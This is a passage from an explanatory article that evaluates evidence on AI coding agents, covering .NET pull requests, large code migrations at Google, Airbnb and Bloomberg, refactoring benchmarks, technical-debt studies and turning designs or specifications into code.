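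The data don't fully support that conclusion. The agent made only 24 pull requests in May 2025, so the 38% is based on about twenty cases. The agent also got access to the packages and written advice at the same time, and the access may explain much of the jump. The monthly rate then stayed around 60% from August to October and around 70% from November, while the team was improving its instructions, choosing tasks better and getting newer models. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites one study in which instruction files barely changed agents' success on benchmark tasks and raised costs, and another in which adding a file raised the merge rate in some projects and lowered it in others.

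Microsoft's figures for its other projects only partly support the idea that instructions matter most in old codebases, which have more unwritten conventions. The agent succeeded 77% of the time in a small codebase begun in 2025, 75% in the decades-old C# compiler, and 65% in Aspire, a project started in 2023. Size may matter more than age. Farrag found that reviewers of agents' code pointed to existing code outside the change more often in larger codebases, with the odds rising by about 35% for each tenfold increase in files. The pattern was similar for pull requests by people, so it seems to come from working in a big codebase, whoever writes the change.

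### Clearing old issues

Of the agent's pull requests, 464 were linked to an issue. A fifth of these dealt with issues over two years old, a few of them about nine years old. Maintainers had agreed that these problems were worth fixing but always had something more urgent to do. Another 39% of the linked issues were less than a day old. Maintainers had either written them for the agent or passed on a new bug report almost at once.

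For the old issues, "time saved" is a misleading measure. If nobody was going to fix a small bug, the agent saved no developer time by fixing it. It produced an extra fix and took some of a reviewer's time. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the fix matters, and years of neglect suggest that many such fixes matter only a little.

A failed attempt can still be useful. One issue was a proposal to make .NET reject certain odd search patterns, such as `^*`. The agent had to alter existing tests to make the change, and Toub realized from those tests that .NET accepted the patterns on purpose. He closed the pull request and the issue, and estimated that finding this out himself would have taken several hours.

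### More changes than reviewers can read

In January 2026 Toub started nine pull requests from his phone around a cross-country flight. He estimated that each would take 30 to 60 minutes to review carefully, so in a few hours he had created five to nine hours of review work, much of it for colleagues. Seven were eventually merged, but three were still open a week later, partly because reviewers had not got to them. Similar review delays can affect a whole company.

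The agent's merged pull requests had a median of 10 comments, compared with 7 for those by people, although these counts include automated messages and the agent's own replies. Toub and one colleague wrote 36% of all human comments on the agent's work. Relying this much on two people is a risk if either tires of commenting, though the number of human commenters grew from 12 in May 2025 to 80 in February 2026.

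The shortage of reviewers also shows in the pull requests that failed. Toub had an AI model sort the 253 closed pull requests by reason. The largest group, 112, were drafts that the system closed automatically after 30 days without activity, and only 41 took a wrong approach. Ehsani and colleagues found a similar pattern in a sample of 600 rejected pull requests from other projects, where 38% had received no meaningful human attention and 23% duplicated other work. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an estimate that only 35.7% of rejections reflect a clear failure by the agent.

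Microsoft therefore attributes the abandoned drafts to poor backlog management. This may understate the agent's failures, because busy reviewers may have glanced at some drafts, found them unpromising and left them to expire.

### Reverts, and the hours nobody counted

Developers later reverted, or undid, 3 of the agent's 535 merged pull requests (0.6%), compared with 33 of 4,251 others (0.8%). Three reverts are too few to show a difference. The agent's changes also had less time to go wrong, because it made 59% of its pull requests in the last three months of the period.

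*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed merged pull requests in many public projects for a full 90 days and found no significant difference between the revert rates for Copilot (12.5%) and people (11.5%). Both rates are high because Kraishan counted any commit that resembled a revert and touched the file the pull request had changed most, and some of those commits probably undid other work. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues likewise found that agents' merged changes introduced bugs about as often as people's, or less often. None of this suggests that the agent's merged code is worse than people's, at least for the tasks people choose to give it.

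The record has no measure of hours saved. Toub estimates the time for single cases, such as the bug that might have taken a day, but nobody timed the prompting, reviewing and repairs, or did comparable tasks without the agent. The account also leaves out the cost of computing. Toub works for the vendor, though he is open about failures and publishes enough figures for others to check his reasoning.

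Toub's own output is the closest thing to a measure of productivity. From May to September 2025, he wrote or assigned to the agent about 16 pull requests a month in dotnet/runtime. From October to March, that rose to about 35 a month, of which the agent wrote 77%. He could now start far more work, but the later pull requests may have been smaller, some were never merged, and colleagues did part of the reviewing.

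His experience is also far from typical. Raida and Hou (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, found that the median popular project using such agents in mid-2025 had one or two pull requests from agents in three months, usually with a single person overseeing them. A project like that has little reason to spend weeks writing instructions, and may have nobody who can spot the right fix in ten minutes.

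## Changing thousands of files the same way: code migrations at Google and Airbnb

Weeks of preparation are easier to justify when thousands of files need nearly the same edit, as in a migration. The best-documented example comes from Google Ads, which has more than 500 million lines of code. Its users, advertising campaigns and dozens of other items each have a numerical ID, which Google originally stored in 32 bits. These IDs could not exceed 2,147,483,647, and Google expected to run out. According to *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025), widening all the IDs to 64 bits by hand would have taken hundreds of engineer-years.

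*Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attempt by Google developers to do a migration by hand. They searched the codebase for one ID's name, then checked and edited the results themselves. Migrating that one ID took about two years.

### Widening one number

Suppose the web shop runs on Java and will soon have more orders than a 32-bit number can count. In the definition of an order, the fix is a single word. The code that reads the number then has to change too:

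```java
int id = order.getId();     // before: int holds 32 bits
long id = order.getId();    // after: long holds 64 bits
```

If a developer misses this line, the program no longer compiles, so the mistake comes to light at once. A line like the next one is more dangerous:

```java
showOrder((int) order.getId());
```

Here `(int)` keeps only the lowest 32 bits of the number. The line still compiles after the change, and it works for every existing order. But order 2,147,483,648 becomes a negative number that matches no order, and order 4,294,967,301 becomes order 5, so a customer sees someone else's purchase.

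Some uses of an ID are harder to spot. In an example from Ziftci and colleagues, a toy shop's program reads the first bit of a toy's ID to decide whether to show a "new" badge. It gets that bit by shifting the ID 31 places, and the 31 has to become 63 when IDs grow from 32 to 64 bits. The old line still compiles, and a search for the ID's name doesn't reveal that the 31 is wrong.

Tests often miss these errors because they use small IDs, such as 1, that fit in either type. Google therefore instructs the model to use test IDs above 10 billion. Forcing 10,000,000,001 into 32 bits turns it into 1,410,065,409, so a test that compares the two numbers fails and reveals the error.

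### The steps of the pipeline

Google's system runs every night until there is nothing left to migrate. The model does only part of the work.

| Step | Ordinary programs | Language model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the places | Trace and filter uses of the ID | Helps decide whether a file still needs changing | Choose the ID, judge unclear cases |
| Edit | Supply the file and likely lines | Writes the edit | Write it if the model fails |
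| Check | Parse, build and run tests | Judges whether the edit was needed | |
| Retry | Pass on the error messages | Repairs the edit | |
| Review | Split the change by code owner | | Correct and approve |
| Roll out | | | Release in stages, watch for faults |

The search uses Kythe, Google's index of which pieces of code refer to which others. It finds every use of the ID, then every reference to those places, and so on for up to five steps. The list deliberately includes more places than need changing. Simple rules then sort the list. For example, a test that sets the ID to −5 needs a larger number, while a line that only names a class can stay as it is. The search can miss uses more than five steps away, so Google relies on tests and gradual releases to catch them.

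The model is a version of Gemini that Google trained further on its own code. It receives the whole file, the suggested lines and a few sentences of instructions, and it may also edit other lines. In one example, three lines used an ID that counted up from a starting value, and the model changed only the starting value. In another, it updated the ID in the code and in a database query stored as text, which a compiler would not have checked.

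The system runs its checks in order from least to most computation. It discards edits that only change spacing or leave code that no longer parses, then asks the model whether the edit was necessary, and finally builds the code and runs the tests. It makes three attempts at each file and picks one at random from those that pass. Nikolov and colleagues also describe a repair loop, in which the model receives the error message from a failed build or test and tries to fix its edit.

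A developer looks through the results before sending them to the code's owners. The changes in the study by Ziftci and colleagues went to 306 reviewers in 149 teams. Two of the IDs were so widely used that the owners had to release the changes slowly, without help from the system.

### Who estimated the 50% saving

Over twelve months, three developers migrated 39 IDs in 595 changes. The model wrote 36% of the changes alone, people revised the model's work in another 38%, and people wrote the remaining 26% themselves. Ziftci and colleagues combine the first two groups to report that the model generated 74% of the changes. Its share was 69% when measured by characters edited. Nikolov and colleagues report 80%, but they compared the model's first version of a change with the final one, which probably leaves out changes people wrote from scratch.

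These edits came to only 93,574 characters, which a typist could enter in about a day, so most of the work must have been finding the places to change, testing and reviewing.

The three developers estimated that the system halved the total time compared with earlier manual migrations, but nobody timed the work. The developers had also helped to shape the system, and Google had defined success as a saving of at least 50%, which may have influenced their estimate. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) repeats the estimate without a new measurement.

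A large saving is still believable, since one ID had once taken two years. But the IDs varied in size. Three of the 39 accounted for two-thirds of the edited characters, and the smallest needed 23 characters edited. Some of the saving also came from ordinary software. The developers liked the system's list of places to change even when they had to write the edits themselves, and the study had no comparison that could show how much of the saving came from the list and how much from the model.

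Google used the same tools to move 5,359 test files from JUnit 3, an old framework for testing Java code, to JUnit 4. This took three months, and Google committed about 87% of the model's code unchanged. Review was the slowest step, so the team limited how many changes it sent out each week. In another migration, which replaced a library for dates and times, technical leads estimated a time saving of 89% for small groups of connected files. Large groups still needed careful ordering and coordination with reviewers.

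### A harder migration at Google

By 2026 Google was using agents for less uniform work. *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes moving machine-learning models from TensorFlow to JAX, two frameworks for building them. The frameworks organise code differently, and similar functions can have different default settings, so a translation that looks faithful may behave differently from the original.

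One agent plans the migration as a series of small steps, using dependencies from Kythe. A second passes on the steps in manageable groups, and a third writes, builds and tests the code. The researchers scored the migrations of six YouTube models against checklists of what each new version should contain. On the two largest models, the full system satisfied 65% and 59% of the items, compared with 9% and 22% for a single agent without the special instructions. On the two smallest, the difference was not statistically significant.

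For two other models, the researchers compared the hours an expert had spent migrating each by hand with the hours needed to review and fix the system's version. The time fell from about 16 hours to 2 for one model (8 times as fast) and from 32 to 5 for the other (6.4 times as fast). This is better evidence than a general impression, but it covers only two models, and the team appears to have derived the system's instructions from those same two, which would inflate the speedup. For small open-source models, experts estimated that the work went only 1.7 times as fast. Many of the migrated models were not yet in use, so the figures leave out faults that might appear later.

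Google's public claims are less cautious. In *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration*, Rogers and Ranganathan (2026) claim that a migration from TensorFlow to JAX was six times faster. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, made a similar claim about a complex migration, but compared it with what was possible a year earlier. Semafor calls such claims "pretty impossible to fact-check".

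### Airbnb's retry loops

Airbnb wanted to move almost 3,500 files of tests for parts of its website from a testing library called Enzyme to a newer one called React Testing Library. Gergely explains in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that an Enzyme test works directly on a component such as a button, while a React Testing Library test works on the page that the user would see. The two versions of a test may have almost no code in common.

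Covey-Brandt's *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs* describes Airbnb's pipeline, which resembles Google's but relies more on retries. The model rewrote a file, then ordinary programs ran its tests and checked it for style and type errors. After each failure, the model received the current file with the error messages and tried again. Most files of simple or medium difficulty passed within ten attempts. For harder ones, the team added up to 50 related files to the prompt.

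The first full run converted 75% of the files in four hours. The engineers then picked five to ten files with a common fault, adjusted the prompts until those files passed, and reran all the remaining files. They repeated this for four days, which raised the share to 97%. They finished the last hundred or so files by hand in another week, starting from the model's failed drafts.

Retrying works well when failures are partly due to chance. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of passing, at least one of ten attempts would pass 97% of the time. But Airbnb's attempts were not independent, and many of the last hundred files had failed 50 to 100 times. Retrying also selects for any answer that passes the checks, including a wrong one. For example, a rewritten test could pass because it checks less than the original. Airbnb says it preserved the tests' intent and coverage, but a test can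 run the same code while checking less, and Covey-Brandt doesn't explain how the team judged intent.

The whole migration took six weeks, compared with an original estimate of 1.5 years of engineering time. Covey-Brandt doesn't explain that estimate either, but it works out to a little under an hour per file, which is reasonable.

A similar migration at Asana, which makes project-management software, shows how much these estimates can vary. In 2026 its engineers used OpenAI's Codex to remove the last 3,000 or so Enzyme files in two weeks, spending about $12,000 on the model and computing. OpenAI compared this with an estimate of five years and $6 million for doing it by hand. OpenAI assumed that an engineer costs $300,000 per year, so $6 million would pay for 20 years of one engineer's work. That is about 13 hours per file, or roughly fifteen times Airbnb's figure for the same kind of conversion.

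Asana told Gergely that it had estimated the work by multiplying a generous time per file by the number of files and adding some clean-up work, without allowing for engineers getting faster with practice. The five-year figure assumed that engineers would treat the migration as a low-priority job rather than work on it continuously. Gergely thinks the cost estimate is probably too high but finds the two weeks credible.

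### When a rewriting script is better

Models do well at migrations because, unlike refactoring that needs design judgement, migrations have a known end state. One set of instructions can therefore work for thousands of files. For the JUnit migration, Google's prompt was essentially the list of rules engineers follow by hand. Builds and tests catch many bad attempts before anyone has to read them. The work is also repetitive, so an hour spent improving a prompt can fix hundreds of files.

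The same features suit a conventional rewriting script, which finds a pattern in the code and replaces it according to a rule. A script handles identical cases the same way, costs little to run and doesn't change when a company updates its model. If a rule is wrong, the errors follow a pattern, so developers can correct the rule and run the script again.

Google relied mainly on scripts when it prepared its software to run on Arm processors as well as x86 ones. In *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale*, Christopher, Crossan and colleagues (2025) counted 38,156 commits, 84% of them generated by conventional tools. Many just added a line to a configuration file. Google could approve such low-risk changes centrally, without asking each team. The researchers built an AI agent to fix the builds and tests that still failed. They tested it by undoing 245 old fixes, and it repaired the code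 in 30% of those cases.

A script is more likely to save time over a model when a migration has many files and few exceptions. In an invented example, a script takes 80 hours to write and a model's pipeline takes 20. Reviewers need one minute per file for the script's predictable edits and five for the model's. The script saves four minutes per file, so it recovers its extra 60 hours after 900 files. If exceptions double the time needed to write the script, the break-even point rises to 2,100 files.

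The cost of running the model matters less. A typical migration with *MigrateLib* (2025), a tool for replacing Python libraries, costs about three cents in model usage. A script can fail altogether if the code has too many special cases, which is why Google considered a purely rule-based JUnit migration infeasible. In *FreshBrew* (2025), a comparison of tools for updating Java projects, the rule-based OpenRewrite could not process 69 of 228 projects, though it is meant to assist developers rather than work alone. A model can also write the script, as in *SPELL* (2026), so that developers can inspect and reuse it.

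### Bloomberg's undecided pull requests

Bloomberg, the financial data company, has combined models and scripts in several ways. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two migrations. One changed the files that control how C++ programs are built, and the other changed how Python programs are packaged. One group of 1,877 C++ projects already followed a strict standard, so a conventional program could convert them without a model. For other C++ projects, a model extracted the settings from the old file and a fixed template wrote the new one. The Python projects varied too much for templates, so the model wrote the changes itself. For types of project with about 20 examples or fewer, the pipeline produced only a rough draft, because tailoring it to them would have taken more effort than it saved.

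The pipelines made 2,333 pull requests between them. At least two months later, most were still waiting for a decision.

| | C++ build files | Python packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 2,039 | 294 |
| Merged | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Rejected | 8.1% | 21.8% |
| No decision | 57.7% | 67.7% |

Corchero and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how well the changes could be checked before review. The pipeline built and tested the C++ projects before sending them to reviewers, but a wrong choice in a Python package might appear only when its owners ran the program. The C++ migration also started earlier and had a part-time engineer to help with reviews, so better checks may not explain the whole gap.

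Bloomberg's experts estimate that a manual migration takes one or two days per project, which puts the merged changes at well over a thousand days of work. That total doesn't subtract the time spent building the pipelines or reviewing, testing and releasing the changes, so it isn't the time saved. These were also low-priority jobs that many teams might have put off for years. But counting only merges misses some of the benefit. Of the 51 Python projects whose owners rejected a pull request, 34 later completed the migration themselves, and 14 of those reused most of the generated changes.

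## Improving the structure of code: what agents' refactorings achieve

A migration has a known end state. With refactoring, somebody may first have to decide what the end state should be. Take the function that places orders in the web shop, which has grown with every new request:

```python
def place_order(order, code):
    total = 0
    for item in order.items:
        total += item.price * item.count
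    if code == "SPRING":
        total *= 0.9
    elif code == "STAFF" and order.customer.is_staff:
        total *= 0.7
    if total < 50:
        total += 5   # delivery
    save(order, total)
    send_receipt(order, total)
```

A developer could ask an agent to move the loop into a new function called `subtotal`. This is a local refactoring with a specified result:

```python
def subtotal(order):
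    total = 0
    for item in order.items:
        total += item.price * item.count
    return total
```

`place_order` now starts with `total = subtotal(order)` and otherwise stays the same. Any correct answer will look much like this one, and a reviewer can check it in a minute.

Suppose the developer instead asks the agent to make the function easier to change. This is a design-level refactoring, because the agent has to choose the new structure. It might separate the price from everything else that happens when an order comes in:

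```python
def place_order(order, code):
    total = price(order, code)
    save(order, total)
    send_receipt(order, total)
```

The shop could then show the price in the basket before the customer orders. Or the agent might move the discount codes into a table, so that the marketing team can add one without a developer. Both versions pass the same tests, which therefore can't show which is better. That depends on what the shop will want to change next, which the code doesn't show.

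### A detailed description or only a hint

Agents do far better when someone else has chosen the structure. For *CodeTaste*, Thillen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) collected 100 large refactorings that developers had made in open-source projects, each changing 92 files on average. They gave agents each task in two forms, a detailed description of about 1,900 characters and a description of about 38 characters that named only an area to improve.

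The researchers compared the agents' refactorings with the developers' own by having a model write about 80 rules per task, describing code patterns that should appear or disappear. An agent's score on a task is the share of rules its version satisfies, or zero if it breaks the project's tests. The best agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

| What the agent received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Detailed description | 69.6% |
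| Area to improve | 7.9% |
| Area to improve, and a request to write a plan first | 15.1% |
| Area to improve, with the best of several plans chosen for it | 20.6% |

In the last case, a model that had seen the detailed description picked the plan closest to it. A developer who has a rough idea of the right structure could do the same, and reading a few plans takes less time than writing one.

When given only an area to improve, GPT-5.2 rarely broke the tests. It scored 7.9% mainly because it made different changes from the developers, so the score is not a success rate. Some of those changes may have been good, and the benchmark doesn't measure how often developers would agree with each other. But when Thillen and colleagues read a sample of the agents' changes, they also found clear faults. Agents sometimes focused on a detail, such as a typo in a class name, and ignored the wider problem.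 Some added a compatibility layer to avoid updating hundreds of import statements.

A detailed description doesn't guarantee a correct refactoring either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied 67% of the rules but passed the tests in only 43% of tasks, which brought its score down to 32%. It tended to run search-and-replace commands across the whole codebase, while GPT-5.2 made edits one by one, which cost more.

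*SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 170 smaller refactorings, averaging 12 files each, with descriptions that experts had rewritten to be precise. GPT-5.2 again came first but solved only 41.2%. This benchmark is stricter, since an agent gets no credit unless every test passes. The most common failure was stopping too early. Agents often changed the central files correctly but missed some of the code that called them, or the configuration and test files. In the web shop, an agent might change `place_order` but not the page where staff enter telephone orders.

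Both benchmarks used models from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones probably do better. Results also depend on the software around the model. GPT-5.2 solved 21.8% of Shi and colleagues' tasks with a minimal set of tools, about half as many as with a fuller set.

### What agents refactor in real projects

Refactoring is already a common use of agents. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,998 commits by agents, almost 90% of them by OpenAI's Codex, in 1,613 open-source Java projects. In 26% of the commits, the agent gave refactoring as an aim in the commit message and the code changes did include refactoring.

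The agents' refactorings were similar in kind to those in an earlier study of human developers. Edits confined to the inside of a function made up 27.6% of the agents' refactorings and 24.4% of the humans'. Agents renamed variables more than twice as often, though (7.6% compared with 3.3%). This similarity is weak evidence about design, because the researchers classed any refactoring that changes only how other code refers to something as "high-level", including giving a function a better name.

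The stated purposes differ more. Agents aimed to remove duplicated code in 1.1% of their refactoring commits, compared with 13.7% of refactorings in an earlier study of Microsoft developers. They aimed to make code reusable in 4.6%, compared with 12.9% in the earlier study. These two aims are the most likely to require design decisions. The comparison is rough, though, because a model assigned the agents' purposes and often used "maintainability" as a catch-all.

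Horikawa and colleagues also ran a tool that counts *code smells*, signs of likely structural problems such as an overlong function or two parts of a program that depend on each other. The median change in the count was zero but the average count fell, so a few commits must have removed many smells while most removed none. Refactorings that changed both a function's contents and the way other code calls it did more, shortening the affected class (a unit that groups data with the functions that use it) by a median of 15 lines. But those lines may have moved to another class, and the researchers did not add up the totals for whole projects.

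The data don't show who chose each refactoring. If developers mostly ask agents to tidy names, most of the recorded refactorings will be name changes, regardless of what else the agents could have done. Horikawa and colleagues suggest that developers find the structural problems and leave the restructuring to agents, which fits the benchmark results.

They also found that 37% of the refactorings were in commits whose messages didn't mention refactoring. Reviewers of such a commit have to check a bug fix and a reorganisation at once. People cause this problem too. *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) found refactoring in 21.4% of the changes agents made to resolve issues, and in a larger share of human developers' changes.

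### Giving the agent a list of problems

A developer can narrow a design-level task without doing the design, by telling the agent what is wrong with the code. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg, 2026) tested this on 24,620 short programs from coding competitions. A small open model refactored each program twice, once unaided and once with a tool that reported code smells and a quality score from 1 to 10. With the reports, the agent shifted from superficial edits towards structural ones. The share of refactorings that kept the program working and improved its score rose by 21 to 26 percentage points, depending on the programming language.

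The agent was trying to raise the same score that the researchers used to judge it, so part of the gain may not reflect better code. Borg works for CodeScene, which sells the tool. The agent also used three to five times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and vendors charge for).

The reports helped most with code that was already fairly good. For code that scored below about 5 in C++ or 7 in Python, they made success less likely, because the agent attempted bigger changes and broke more programs. The agent could not run the tests, which the researchers withheld to imitate a poorly tested project. So the reports hindered the agent on the kind of code many teams would most like to hand over, which is badly structured and has few tests.

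### Speed and complexity after a project adopts AI

A codebase can get worse even when each refactoring looks harmless, because developers and agents are also adding code. Developers usually call the result *technical debt*, meaning poor structure that saves time now but makes later changes slower.

Three studies by overlapping groups of researchers measured this in open-source projects. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed 806 projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) studied 518 projects that began accepting pull requests from agents. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) split those 518 projects by whether they contained written instructions or other settings for AI tools.

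All three compared changes in projects that adopted the tool with changes in similar projects that had not. If adopters' output grew by 50% and the others' grew by 20%, the estimated effect would be a 25% increase (1.5/1.2 = 1.25). A program called SonarQube counted warnings about possible faults and measured complexity, which rises as branching and nesting make code harder to follow.

| Projects | Commits | Lines added | Warnings | Complexity |
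|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted Cursor | +3%* | +29% | +30% | +42% |
| Adopted agents as their first visible AI tool | +36% | +77% | +18% | +35% |
| – of these, without written instructions | +38% | +48% | +24% | +53% |
| – of these, with written instructions | +28% | +69% | +14% | +27% |
| Adopted agents after an AI code editor | +3%* | −6%* | +19%* | +43% |

An asterisk marks an estimate that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

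Projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month. That gain was gone after two months, but the extra warnings and complexity remained. The gain lasted longer in projects where agents were the first AI tool, which were still adding at least 49% more lines after six months. Projects that had already used an AI editor got a small, short-lived increase in commits from agents.

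Technical debt explains only part of Cursor's fading gain. In another model, He and colleagues estimated how complexity affects the lines a project adds in the following month. Their coefficient of −0.718 on a logarithmic scale implies that 42% more complexity would reduce the lines added by about 22% (1.42^−0.718 ≈ 0.78). Complexity would have to rise by about 300% to cancel Cursor's benefit entirely. Some developers probably also stopped using Cursor, since projects kept a speed gain in months when developers were still editing its settings.

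The increases in warnings and complexity are also totals for the whole codebase, so they partly reflect its growth. When He and colleagues accounted for size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity shrank to 9%. The 9% is better evidence that the code itself was harder to follow. The rest may be an ordinary drawback of having more code, which is worth accepting if users wanted the new features.

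The results for agents are less certain. In projects that had already used an AI editor, complexity was unusually high two months before the first pull request from an agent, so the agents can't have caused all of the increase. That group is also small, with 117 projects and 73 comparison projects.

### Written instructions and code quality

Complexity grew about half as much in projects with written instructions, but this is weak evidence for the .NET team's view that preparation matters, because the difference could easily be chance. On the logarithmic scale, the estimates are 0.423 without instructions and 0.236 with them, with standard errors of 0.118 and 0.077. If the errors are independent, the difference of 0.187 has a standard error of about 0.14, which makes it about 1.3 standard errors.

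The projects with instructions were also more popular and more active, and their developers may have reviewed code more carefully even without the instructions. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues recorded the instructions as they stood in November 2025, so some teams may have written them only after adopting agents. The researchers present the result as a hypothesis for others to test. In a separate sample of company projects, they found that developers never changed 74% of instruction files after first saving them, so if the effect is real, teams could get it with little effort.

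### Can someone else extend the code?

Warnings and complexity scores only approximate what a team cares about, which is how hard the code will be to change. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) measured that directly in an experiment run from October 2024 to January 2025 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers.

In the first phase, developers submitted 76 solutions that added a feature to a small Java website for finding recipes, and they used AI for 39 of them. Developers who used AI had a median time 30.7% lower than those who didn't. The researchers let developers choose whether to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Better knowledge of Java is unlikely to explain the faster times, because the AI group had slightly more Java beginners.

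In the second phase, 75 new participants each received one of these solutions at random and added another feature without AI.

| Second phase | Code written with AI | Code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 | 35 |
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average quality score (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of code that tests run | 70% | 70% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The 95% interval for working time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code, so the experiment gives no sign of harm but can't rule out a moderate slowdown. The researchers had wanted 128 people in this phase. About half of all participants took breaks, and many of them had to estimate their working time afterwards.

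Both features required changes to the site's search function, which was overgrown in much the same way as `place_order`. Neither group produced consistently better structure than the other. In the first phase, 72% of the AI users removed the search function's main structural problem, a series of separate blocks of nested logic, compared with 46% of the others. But only 18% of the AI users fully simplified at least one overly complex function, compared with 32% of the others.

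### Why the findings differ

The experiment and the project studies may not conflict. If AI-assisted code took 20% longer to extend, Borg and colleagues could easily have missed the difference, but a team would notice it over a year of changes.

The studies also measured different things. Borg and colleagues' quality score is an average over the codebase, so the amount of code has little effect on it. One participant used AI to add 10,788 lines to a system of about 2,500 and got the second-highest score of the first phase. About 90% of those lines were comments, tests and a ready-made styling library. The totals in the project studies, by contrast, rise when a project adds more code of the same quality. A codebase can therefore become harder to manage even if each new function is as clean as the old ones.

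Time and supervision matter too. In the experiment, developers extended each solution once. They knew they were in a study, and their code had to pass a set of tests. The Cursor projects kept growing for months, and half of them had three contributors or fewer, so there may have been nobody to question a complicated change. A company with thorough reviews might accumulate less technical debt than these projects did.

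The tools also differed. Most AI users in the experiment used autocomplete or chat, and none handed the whole task to an agent. They had read or written much of their code before anyone else had to extend it, which is less likely when an agent edits dozens of files at once.

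## Turning a design into working code: mock-ups, specifications and ports

When developers build something new, they work from a design, which may be a picture of a screen, a written description or an existing program they want to reproduce. A picture shows how the result should look but specifies little else. An existing program with thorough tests specifies nearly everything the new one has to do, and agents have now rebuilt some very large programs from this kind of design.

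### From a picture to a page

Designers often draw screens in a design program called Figma, and developers then write the *front end*, the part of the software that customers see and click. Suppose the web shop's designer adds a "Cancel order" button to the order page. With the right colours, either of these lines could reproduce the picture:

```html
<div style="position: absolute; left: 812px; top: 340px">Cancel order</div>
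<Button onClick={cancelOrder}>Cancel order</Button>
```

The two lines differ in ways that the picture doesn't show. The first puts the text 812 pixels from the left edge, which is off the screen on most phones. Clicking the text does nothing, customers can't reach it with the keyboard, and the software that reads pages aloud to blind customers doesn't announce it as a button. The second line reuses the shop's existing button component, so the button will change along with the shop's other buttons.

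Early benchmarks gave models only a picture of the design. *Figma2Code* (Gui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Design2Code (2024) was the first to use real web pages, with 484 in total. *Figma2Code*'s own benchmark has 213 pages from designs that Figma users had shared. It also gives models the icons, the images and the data in the design file, such as each element's size and position.

The benchmark uses two measures of how closely the generated page matches the design. The first measures overall similarity. A vision model converts the design and a screenshot of the page into two vectors (lists of numbers), and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The second compares the two images pixel by pixel and averages the differences.

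Gui and colleagues also measured how much of the code relies on fixed positions, which adapt badly to other screens. They counted tags that describe an element's purpose, such as "header" or "article", and one-off style values, such as a width of exactly 123 pixels.

| | Similarity | Pixel error | Fixed positions | Descriptive tags | One-off values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.84 | 0.19 | 14% | 15% | 38% |
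| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.19 | 11% | 29% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 10% | 20% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.22 | 3% | 25% | 2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.62 | 0.24 | 1% | 36% | 1% |
| Rule-based converter | 0.62 | 0.12 | 58% | 0% | 25% |

Of the ten models the researchers tested, the four that matched the designs most closely also relied most on fixed positions and one-off values. The researchers think this is partly because models copy coordinates and sizes straight from the design file. The rule-based converter, a Figma plug-in that doesn't use a model, had a lower pixel error than any model. But it relied on fixed positions and one-off values even more, so a front-end developer would probably have to rewrite its code.

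The design file is still useful. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 scored 0.57 for similarity when given only the picture and 0.69 when also given the file, and the share of fixed positions rose only to 3%.

These models all date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may handle layout better. The code measures are rough, and none of them checks what a button does or whether the code reuses existing components. *GameReplica* (2026) comes closer to testing behaviour, because agents have to rebuild web games from pixels alone. Likeness scores also don't measure how much time a developer saves, which depends on how long it takes to add the missing behaviour and correct the layout.

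### From a paragraph to a specification

A written description can cover behaviour. Here is one for the new button:

> Customers can cancel an order until it ships. The shop refunds the payment, returns the items to stock and sends a confirmation e-mail.

An agent could start building from this straight away, but in *specification-first development*, the developer and the agent first settle the details in writing. They turn the paragraph into requirements, which state exactly what the program must do. Next they plan how to build it in this codebase and split the plan into small tasks. The agent then writes the code and tests. The developer can correct each document before the agent continues, while mistakes are still easy to fix.

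Even this short paragraph leaves a lot open:

| Wording | Decision still to make |
|---|---|
| "Customers" | Can someone who ordered without an account cancel? |
| "until it ships" | What if one of two parcels has already left? |
| "refunds the payment" | Does that include the delivery fee? |
| "returns the items to stock" | What if the shop no longer sells one of them? |

The paragraph also doesn't mention discount codes, which the customer may not be able to reuse, or the accounting program, which may already have the invoice.

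Suppose the shop's owner decides that customers get the delivery fee back if nothing has left the warehouse. The developer or the agent can turn that requirement into a test:

```python
def test_full_refund_before_shipping():
    order = paid_order(goods=40, delivery=5)
    cancel(order)
    assert order.refunded == 45
```

The order of the steps in the plan also matters. If the program returns the items to stock first and the refund then fails, the shop may sell the items to someone else while it still has the first customer's money.

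A person has to read the requirements or the tests, because an agent can make the same mistake in both the code and the tests. If it wrongly assumes that delivery fees are non-refundable, it will write code that refunds 40 and a test that expects 40, and the test will pass.

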